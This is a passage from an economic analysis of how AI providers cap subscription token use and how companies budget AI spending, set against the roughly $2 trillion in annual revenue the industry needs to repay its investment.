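These figures assume that nobody cancels. If all ten heavy users left because of the limit, profit would rise from $5,200 to $7,200, because each still costs $300 to serve but pays only $100. A heavy user who buys extra tokens, however, brings in $150 of profit, so the provider wants to keep them. Each light user brings in $80 of profit, so the limit would reduce profit if it drove many of them away, which could happen if heavy users were the ones recommending the product to colleagues.

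The example also assumes that costs fall as soon as customers use fewer tokens, which is not true of chips on long contracts unless the provider finds another use for them.

The limit cuts token use by 59% while raising profit by $7,000. Even after the metered purchases, the provider sells 30% fewer tokens than at the start, which puts it further from Sommer's target of 10 sextillion tokens a year. But its revenue has risen by 70%, so the multiple by which revenue must still grow to reach any given goal is 41% smaller. Token use can also grow while losses increase. If the ten heavy users had doubled their use with no limit in place, token use would have risen by 85% and the monthly loss would have grown from $1,800 to $11,800.

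Limits could still hold back the growth that investors need, because heavy users are often the first to find new uses for agents, and some of those uses might later have spread to customers who would pay for them. When Anthropic announced limits on round-the-clock use, it also described such use as "remarkable" and said it wanted to make it possible.

### From counting requests to counting tokens

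Cursor was one of the first companies to change its terms. In June 2025 it replaced the 500 fast requests a month in its $20 plan with $20 of model use at the prices developers pay. Cursor said in a blog post that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. It also apologised for communicating the change badly and offered refunds to customers with unexpected charges.

Anthropic kept its flat plans but capped them more tightly. It already limited use in each five-hour period, and on 28 August 2025 it added weekly limits, as VentureBeat reported. The company expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It said a few users were very costly to support, including one who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". Many developers complained that Anthropic was punishing everyone for the behaviour of a few.

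In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their allowance through OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and similar outside tools. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes an email in which the company blamed the "outsized strain" these tools put on its systems. Subscribers could still use the tools if they paid separately, and Anthropic gave those affected a one-time credit equal to a month's fee, according to The Decoder.

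OpenClaw users were already subject to the weekly limits, so Anthropic must have found these users costly even when they stayed within their allowance. This is probably because most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused, while an agent that runs continuously can use all of it. In the worked example, the limit of 300 million tokens is three times what the $100 fee covers. If all 100 subscribers reached it, the provider would spend $30,000 and receive $10,000 in fees.

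GitHub went furthest. In April 2026 it paused new sign-ups for most individual Copilot plans, tightened their limits and removed Anthropic's expensive Opus models from the $10 plan. GitHub said that "a handful of requests" now commonly cost more than the monthly fee. A week later it announced that from 1 June every plan would include a monthly budget of credits, which customers would spend on tokens at each model's list price. It left subscription fees unchanged, but customers who ran out could no longer continue on a cheaper model at no charge. Simple code completions remained unlimited.

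GitHub first set the token budgets equal to the subscription fees. After customers asked whether this would be enough, it added an extra allowance that it can change as model prices and efficiency change, and introduced a $100 plan. According to GitHub, by the start of June $10 bought $15 of tokens, $39 bought $70 and $100 bought $200.

OpenAI made a similar change in stages. On 2 April 2026 it began charging for Codex, its coding agent, by the token instead of by the message, according to *How Much Does Codex Cost?* (2026). Subscribers who use up their allowance can buy credits. OpenAI charges 250 credits per million input tokens and 1,250 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra in its Word and Excel tools. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, values a credit at 4 cents, so these prices are $10 and $50. They match OpenAI's list prices, so a subscriber who reaches the limit goes from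 paying nothing for the next token to paying the full list price.

In December OpenAI combined the ChatGPT and Codex allowances on its Plus, Pro and Business plans and began measuring both in tokens. Instant chat, the quickest kind of answer, does not count towards the total. OpenAI expects most users to wait for a reset no more often than before, according to its *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the new allowance.

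Just before the change, OpenAI admitted that it had been deducting too little from subscribers' allowances for work done with GPT-6.2, its newest model. Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, reports that correcting the mistake would make customers reach their limits up to 40% faster. The figure is 40% for the Astra version and 25% for the smaller Sol, according to Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI corrige une erreur et réduit votre quota Codex avec GPT-6.2*, and OpenAI offered subscribers one free reset in compensation. If the same work now uses 1.4 times as much of the allowance with Astra and 1.25 times as much with Sol, a subscription buys 29% less work with Astra and 20% less with Sol.

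For subscribers who use their whole allowance, this raises the effective price even though the list price stays the same. They also find the increase hard to check. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes a subscriber who used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes. At that rate, the whole allowance would last 28 minutes. Other users asked OpenAI to show more clearly how it calculates their usage.

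### Rationing chips or containing losses

Providers might limit subscribers because they have too few chips to meet demand, or because some subscribers cost more to serve than they pay. These two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | Too few chips | Subscribers who cost too much |
|---|---|---|
| Busy hours | Tighter limits at peak times | The same limit at any hour |
| New chips arrive | Looser limits | No change, unless the new chips are cheaper |
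| Metered sales | Limits on metered customers too | As many tokens as customers will pay for |

Anthropic's usage limits in early 2026 fit the shortage explanation. Claude Code subscribers on Pro and Max plans had lower limits at peak hours, when a request competes with other customers' requests for the same chips. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that the company rationed access to avoid overwhelming its servers. Anthropic's main services were available only about 99.1% of the time, equivalent to almost 80 hours of downtime a year.

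A weekly limit is poorly suited to managing peak demand, because a token used at 3 a.m. on Sunday counts as much as one used at noon on Monday. In April, GitHub said that its session limits existed mainly to prevent overload at peak times, and that it had introduced weekly limits to control long, parallel jobs with "prohibitively high costs".

Anthropic's changes to its limits when it secured more chips support the same division. On 6 May 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, gaining more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) connects the deal to Anthropic's struggle to meet developer demand. On the same day Anthropic doubled its five-hour limits for Claude Code and abolished the peak-hour reduction. A week later it raised weekly limits by 50%, but only as a promotion with an end date, according to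 Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026).

The company extended the promotion until 14 September and then replaced it with a permanent increase of 25% over the original level. Reece (2026), a blogger, called the announcement convoluted, because going from 150% to 125% of the original limit is a 17% cut. On 30 October Anthropic began removing the five-hour limit for subscribers to its $200 Ultra plan once it had verified their accounts to prevent fraud, but it left their weekly limit unchanged (EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026)).

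Between May and October, Anthropic relaxed the limits that spread use over the day much more than it relaxed those that control a subscriber's total cost. The September cut is harder to interpret because Anthropic was renting extra capacity at a premium that quarter, so its chips were both scarce and expensive.

Morph reports that OpenAI, by contrast, brought back the five-hour limit on the $20 Plus plan on 25 August, though not on the more expensive Pro plans. A five-hour limit adds little to a weekly one unless load at busy times is a problem, so OpenAI was probably still short of capacity at those times.

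The evidence from metered sales is mixed. Anthropic raised the limits on metered use of its Opus models on the day of the SpaceX deal, so it had been restricting customers who paid for every token. Losses on subscriptions do not easily explain that. GitHub, by contrast, had promised to loosen limits once metered billing began, and its *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) followed on 17 June, about two weeks after the switch. In the announcement, GitHub mentions no new chips and invites customers who exhaust their credits to buy more. But it reopened sign-ups gradually, which suggests that it was still watching the load.

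Anthropic's offer to let OpenClaw users continue if they paid separately does not prove that the problem was money rather than a shortage of chips. A metered price can ease a shortage without adding chips, because it reduces use. In the worked example, the heavy users bought back only half of the usage they had lost, which freed capacity for other customers.

During a shortage, both explanations lead a provider to restrict heavy subscribers. A subscriber who uses 1,000 million tokens pays 10 cents per million, and serving those tokens costs the provider $1 per million. But if the provider has no spare chips, the real cost is the $2 per million that a metered customer would have paid for the same capacity. The provider will therefore restrict subscribers before metered customers, even if it could afford to keep serving the subscribers. When supply catches up, the cost falls back to $1 per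 million, and limits should loosen but not disappear.

The cases therefore give some support to both sides of the argument about demand. When providers limit usage because chips are scarce, customers want more tokens than the counts show, and some would pay for them. But if the limits are meant to contain losses, earlier token counts included use that customers would not have bought at a price covering its direct cost. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger, because providers do not publish how many of their tokens go to subscribers at their limits. Subscriptions bring in only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue but probably account for a larger share of its tokens.

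### What a subscription's tokens are worth

List prices exceed the cost of serving tokens and overstate what a subscriber would otherwise have paid for them. Critics often use these prices to say that a subscription gives away tokens worth many times its price. Zitron puts the multiple at 8 to 13.5, and in Anthropic's own example of the $200 plan it is at least 100.

Each heavy user in the worked example initially uses 1,000 million tokens, worth $2,000 at the metered price, or 20 times the subscription fee. The provider spends $1,000 serving each of them. When it imposes the limit, it earns only $700 more from each, because they go without half of the tokens the limit removes. Twenty times the fee is the correct value of the tokens at the metered price, but it overstates both the provider's cost and the sales it gave up.

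The table shows how much usage, valued at list prices, a provider can include per subscription dollar before it loses money, and what it would cost to serve a user at the top of Zitron's range.

| Serving cost as a share of list price | Break-even use per dollar paid | Cost of $13.50 of use |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $6.67 | $2.03 |
| 30% | $3.33 | $4.05 |
| 50% | $2.00 | $6.75 |

If serving tokens costs 15% of their price, roughly Anthropic's share in the first half of 2026, a subscriber who used $20,000 of tokens on a $200 plan would cost the company $3,000. Margins were lower in 2025, so the loss would have been greater. Anthropic therefore had good reason to stop such use, but it expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

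Ignoring caching can exaggerate the figures further. For the hundred-step agent session described earlier, valuing the input at the ordinary price would overstate the input's list-price value nearly 14-fold.

UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, an investor's newsletter, makes the stronger claim that $20 plans can cost more than $100 a month to serve, but gives no source. At the highest serving cost estimated earlier, 83 cents per million tokens, a subscriber would have to use about 120 million tokens a month to cost $100. A programmer who runs agents every day could use that many, but someone who asks a chatbot a few questions would use far fewer.

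The claim that subscriptions cost five times what they earn cannot be true of Anthropic's average subscriber. At that ratio, its subscriptions would have cost about $35 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Anthropic spent roughly $20 billion on all computing in that period, including training. OpenAI publishes no accounts that would allow the same check.

GitHub's plans show how large a multiple of the subscription price a provider was willing to offer openly in tokens. A $100 subscription includes tokens worth $200 at list price. If a customer uses all of them, GitHub still covers its direct cost as long as it pays no more than half the list price. If customers use 60% of the budget on average, it can pay up to 83% of list price. GitHub's multiples are far below Zitron's, which suggests that GitHub did not think it could afford multiples close to those.

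### Why plans come in tiers

Limits would exist even if chips were plentiful and no subscriber lost the provider money. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's *The Economics of Large Language Models* studies a single seller whose customers use a model for many tasks. The seller knows how much customers' needs vary but not what any one customer would pay. If it offered everyone a large allowance at a high price, customers with modest needs would not buy, and if it lowered the price, customers with large needs would pay much less than they were willing to.

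The seller's best strategy is a menu of token budgets from which customers choose for themselves. Bergemann and colleagues show that a customer's values for all the different tasks can collapse into one number, θ. A plan with quality Q, which rises with the number of tokens, is worth θ × Q to that customer. The seller chooses the quality for each type of customer so that

θ − (1 − F(θ)) ÷ f(θ) = C′(Q)

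C′(Q) is the cost of a small increase in quality, F(θ) is the share of customers with values up to θ, and f(θ) is the density of customers at θ. Without the subtracted term, every customer would get tokens until another token was worth no more than it cost. The subtracted term reduces that amount for all but the most demanding customers.

For example, suppose customers' values are spread evenly from zero up to a maximum, quality rises with the square root of the number of tokens, and tokens cost $1 per million to serve. Scaling the amounts so that the most demanding customer gets 200 million tokens, the formula gives these two plans from the full menu:

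| Customer | Tokens offered | Tokens that would be worth their cost | Price | Price per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of the maximum value | 50 million | 112.5 million | $125 | $2.50 |
| Maximum value | 200 million | 200 million | $300 | $1.50 |

The customer in the first row would pay the cost of serving more than twice as many tokens as the plan allows. The seller withholds them because a more generous plan would attract customers with greater needs who would otherwise buy a larger, more expensive one. A tight limit on a cheap plan is therefore partly a way to sell the next plan up, whatever the state of the chip market.

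Actual plans give discounts for larger quantities, as predicted. Anthropic's $100 and $200 plans were called Max 5x and Max 20x until October, so twice the price nominally bought four times the use. GitHub charges 67 cents per dollar of tokens on its $10 plan, 56 cents on the $39 plan and 50 cents on the $100 plan. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed Pro limits at 5 or 20 times those of the Plus plan.

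The theory also helps explain why Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI all replaced counts of requests or messages with budgets that customers can spend as they like. Only the customer knows which tasks deserve a long session with an expensive model. Under one assumption about how values vary, Bergemann and colleagues prove that such a budget earns the seller as much as any more detailed contract, such as separate caps for each kind of task. But in their model the cost of a token is the same at every hour, so the model cannot explain five-hour limits or peak-hour rules.

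Competition makes the middle plans more generous. In a second version of the economic model, a leading seller faces rivals that sell a weaker AI model at cost, much as hosts of open-weight models do. Customers who value the service least buy only from the rivals. Those in the middle buy only from the leader, which gives them just enough tokens that they have no reason to buy more from the rivals. The most demanding customers also stay with the leader. If open-weight models keep improving, frontier developers may have to loosen limits on their mid-priced plans even when the extra tokens bring in no extra revenue.

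## How much buyers are willing to spend

Providers limit token use, and so do many of the companies that buy tokens for their staff. These companies now set monthly budgets, although at the start of 2026 some were urging employees to use as many tokens as they could.

### From leaderboards to budgets

*TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how Meta and Salesforce earlier encouraged heavy token use in the hope of raising productivity, a practice people in the industry called "tokenmaxxing". A Meta employee built a dashboard that ranked the company's top 250 users. Staff competed for titles such as "Token Legend", and some had AI agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. The top-ranked user used about 280 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost $168,000 at 60 cents per million. The chief executive of Nvidia, which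 sells AI chips, said that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year.

These contests produced token use that nobody needed, but they account for little of the worldwide growth. Meta's 60 trillion tokens in a month were less than 1% of the world total by Sommer's estimate.

Amazon and Meta had closed their leaderboards by the end of May, according to Roytburg. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI's free-for-all era may be coming to an end* that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and that its chief operating officer said the spending was getting harder to justify. Uber then capped each employee's AI spending at $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request.

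Companies also save money by using cheaper models. Some make a mid-priced model the default, so employees have to choose the expensive one. Others use routing software, which sends simple tasks to a small model and hard ones to a frontier model. Leaving caching aside, Claude Haiku 4.5 costs a quarter as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so a company that moved 70% of its tokens from Opus to Haiku would cut its bill by just over half. If Haiku failed at a fifth of that work and the company repeated it on Opus, the company would still pay the provider 38% less than before, while using 14% more tokens.

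### Caps at more than 50 companies

SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 companies, and most had set a hard cap. The amounts varied widely.

| Company | Monthly budget per employee |
|---|---|
| Travel technology company | $200 by default, up to tens of thousands for some roles |
| Aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 |
| Pharmaceutical company | $500 |
| Cybersecurity company | $800 for junior staff, $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff |
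| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 |

The cybersecurity company treats its budget as a guideline, and an employee who exceeds it talks to a manager. A large American airline sets no standard amount and pays for tokens out of the revenue it expects from each project. Some companies have no cap, either because they give staff so few AI tools that cost isn't a concern or because they think the extra output justifies the bill.

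The caps restrict the heaviest users. At the aerospace manufacturer, some employees used up their $250 in four days. The company switched off the Opus model, and its managers worry that larger budgets would lead people to automate tasks such as writing emails. At other companies, employees draft ideas in a Microsoft chatbot that does not count towards their allowance, then use their tokens on Claude or Codex.

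Most employees, however, spend far less than their limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers spend an average of $150 to $250 a month on Claude Code, and only one user in ten spends more than $30 a day. The travel company spends a little under $10 million a year on AI for 1,500 employees, or about $550 a month each. Its default budget is only $200, so employees with exemptions must account for most of the spending.

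Huang and colleagues concluded in June that AI budgets faced no material risk in the second half of 2026, and expected the API businesses of OpenAI and Anthropic to keep adding revenue at the same pace. Their evidence is informal, and they met some of the companies at an AI conference, where enthusiasts are likely to be over-represented. SemiAnalysis also sells investors a model of token demand. Anthropic's total revenue has since grown by less than that forecast would suggest. It rose by $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

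### Spending per employee

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) introduced a measure of AI spending per employee, based on actual payments by more than 70,000 American businesses. The table gives the median for the top 1% of firms, the top 10%, and all firms. The September amounts are calculated from the changes Ramp reported for October.

| Month in 2026 | Top 1% | Top 10% | Median firm |
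|---|---|---|---|
| May | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 |
| July | $7,976 (revised from about $7,400) | $650 | $11.95 |
| August | $7,205 | – | – |
| September | About $9,400 | About $800 | $15.39 |
| October | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

The August cut of 9.7% alarmed investors because the top 1% of firms supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. To offset a cut of that size, the other firms would have to spend almost 40% more. Ramp suggested several causes, including summer holidays, price cuts and cheaper default models, and warned that estimates for such a small group are volatile. By October the top firms were spending 28% more than in July.

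A typical company is unlikely ever to spend like the top 1%. Kharazian describes these firms as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. According to TechInformed, Ramp's measure includes rented chips as well as tokens. Some AI start-ups also buy tokens to run products they sell, so their bills depend on how many customers they have, and their spending per employee is enormous because they have few staff.

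The sample is skewed in other ways. Ramp's customers use more technology than most American companies, and Ramp sells tools for controlling AI spending. In the other direction, the data omit employees' use of free tools and, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes, AI features built into other software.

*How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at American firms in March about their total AI spending, including hardware, training and support staff. Firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. But more than half expected to spend $200 or less, which is consistent with the $137 a year that Ramp's median firm was paying in May. The top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800 a year, while the median for Ramp's top tenth was about $7,300. The two sources therefore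 agree about ordinary firms, but Ramp's sample seems to contain more heavy spenders.

If all private employers in the United States spent the survey average, their total would be about $280 billion. To provide the required $2 trillion a year on their own, they would have to spend about $14,800 per employee, or $1,230 a month. That is 50% more than firms in Ramp's top tenth spend now. If customers abroad paid half, the American share would be about $615 per employee a month, somewhat less than those firms spend now. Ordinary firms would therefore have to spend roughly as much as today's heavy users to produce the required revenue.

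### Whether caps are a ceiling on demand

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* gives evidence that businesses won't pay much extra for a slightly better model, but it doesn't show that they have reached a limit on total AI spending. It described businesses in July as "hitting their limit", mainly because Claude Fable 5, then the most capable and most expensive model on sale, made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending. Ramp called the model's price a new upper bound on what businesses will pay. But these figures cover one month of a new model, and buyers who chose a rival or an older Claude model were still buying AI.

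Spending is also concentrated in coding. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and SemiAnalysis attributes more than 70% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue to coding. Even if all the world's 30 million developers spent $2,000 a month, the highest of the common caps, the total would be $720 billion a year. Developers could therefore supply the required revenue only if companies raised their caps severalfold. Lorica doubts that demand from other office work will grow in the same way. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies may write more of it, but processing insurance claims faster does not create more claims.

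Agents that work without supervision could take spending beyond what a per-employee budget allows. But among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share of the week's tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Stevens. This deeper weekend drop suggests that employees still start most of the work.

The caps can also be read as ordinary cost control. Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at Amazon, told Nolan that early cloud customers were similarly shocked by how much they were spending, and then learned to budget. Amazon sells cloud computing and AI, so he has an interest in saying this, but the details of the caps support him. Companies grant exceptions, the travel company expects to raise its budgets soon, and an average Claude Code user could spend eight times as much before reaching a $2,000 cap. Setting a budget for AI also means that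 a finance department has accepted it as a regular expense.

Spending has kept rising under the caps. Between May and October it rose by 37% per employee at the top 1% of Ramp's firms, 31% at the top 10% and 43% at the median firm. At those rates it would roughly double in a year, close to the 2.1-fold annual growth that OpenAI and Anthropic need to reach $2 trillion in four years. But most of the increase came by September. In October total AI spending rose by only 1.65%, which would be about 22% a year if it continued. The caps look more like cost control than a ceiling on spending, but the required pace leaves little room for months as slow as October.

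### What buyers get for the money

Budgets will keep rising only if the spending pays off. SemiAnalysis heard stories of large gains, including one from an Amazon recruiter who said AI had halved the time needed to place senior engineers. Studies of many companies have found much smaller effects.

In an earlier survey by Barrero and colleagues, published in February, 78% of American firms were using AI, but executives reported little effect so far on productivity or employment. They expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% over the following three years. If a worker produces $150,000 of value a year, that gain is worth about $3,400. It would justify the $2,068 per employee that firms expected to spend in 2026, but not $14,800. The executives answered before agents had spread widely, and they may expect larger gains now.

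Company accounts do not yet show a gain either. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, reports that Apollo's chief economist found no rise in profit margins, or in revenue per worker after inflation, at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. This is weak evidence that AI fails to pay, because most companies spend too little on it for a return to be visible. If a company spent $200 per employee and got back three times as much, the net gain of $400 per employee would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales and wages. Competition may also lead companies to pass the gains on to customers through lower prices.

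*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026), a study by economists at Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, linked spending and staffing records for more than 21,000 American firms. Employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10%, and Ramp's *2026 Summer Business Spending Report* (2026) attributes the whole gain to firms that used it intensively. The study measures headcount, not profit, and firms that are already growing may be the most willing to buy AI.

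Some of the value goes to people who pay little or nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, the difference between what people would be willing to pay and what they do pay, is $172 billion a year. Providers could collect part of it through higher prices or advertising, but the whole amount is less than 9% of $2 trillion.

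### The forecast that coding will cost more than developers

Gartner (2026) predicted in June that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. If that happened worldwide, spending on AI coding alone might repay the investment. With 30 million developers, spending would need to average only $67,000 per developer to reach $2 trillion.

Gartner does not publish the salary or the calculation behind the forecast. If the salary is $100,000 and present spending is $200 a month per developer, the middle of Anthropic's range for Claude Code, spending would have to rise about 42-fold by the end of 2028, or 4.4-fold a year, to reach that salary. Uber's cap of $1,500 a month allows $18,000 a year, less than a fifth of the same salary.

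The forecast depends on three stated assumptions. The first, that vendors will charge by use instead of by seat, is already coming true. The second, that light users will become regular ones, is plausible, since most developers are far below their caps. The third is that model prices will rise because providers have to recover their investment, but the prices businesses pay have been falling since March. If those prices fell by two-thirds by the end of 2028, in line with Gartner's own forecast for costs, each developer would have to use about 125 times as many tokens for the forecast to hold.

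Employers would also need a reason to pay. A company that spends $100,000 on a developer's salary and $100,000 on tokens has doubled the cost of that developer, who must produce twice as much for the company to break even. In the same release, Gartner advises companies to set token thresholds, send simple tasks to small models and review heavy use regularly. The forecast is best read as a warning about how high spending could go without controls, and the budgets companies have adopted make it less likely to come true.

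### Five percent of knowledge work

According to Lorica, Anthropic's prospectus puts the value that knowledge workers generate at more than $40 trillion a year, and $2 trillion is 5% of that. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026) explains the reasoning behind such figures. Ordinary software helps people work, but if a model can do a whole job, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output", as the venture investor Alex Brunicki puts it.

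The required revenue is conceivable on this comparison, because it does not exceed the value of the work that AI might do. An employer could reasonably spend 5% of that value on a tool that added more than that. However, Lorica notes that the value of knowledge work is not the same as the revenue available to model providers.

Buyers pay for the value AI adds, and they expect to keep some of it. Executives forecast a 2.25% gain, which would be worth $900 billion across $40 trillion of knowledge work. Even if sellers captured all of that, it would be less than half of the $2 trillion in revenue they need. For sellers to earn $2 trillion while customers kept three-quarters of the benefit, AI would have to add $8 trillion, or 20% of the value of all knowledge work.

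When AI replaces workers, the seller may earn far less than the wages saved. Suppose a company pays a lawyer $1,000 to review a contract, and an agent can do the same review with $5 of tokens. A provider with no competitors might charge several hundred dollars. If several providers could supply the agent, competition would push the price towards $5, and most of the saving would go to the company or its customers. The review would then add very little to the revenue that has to repay the data centres.
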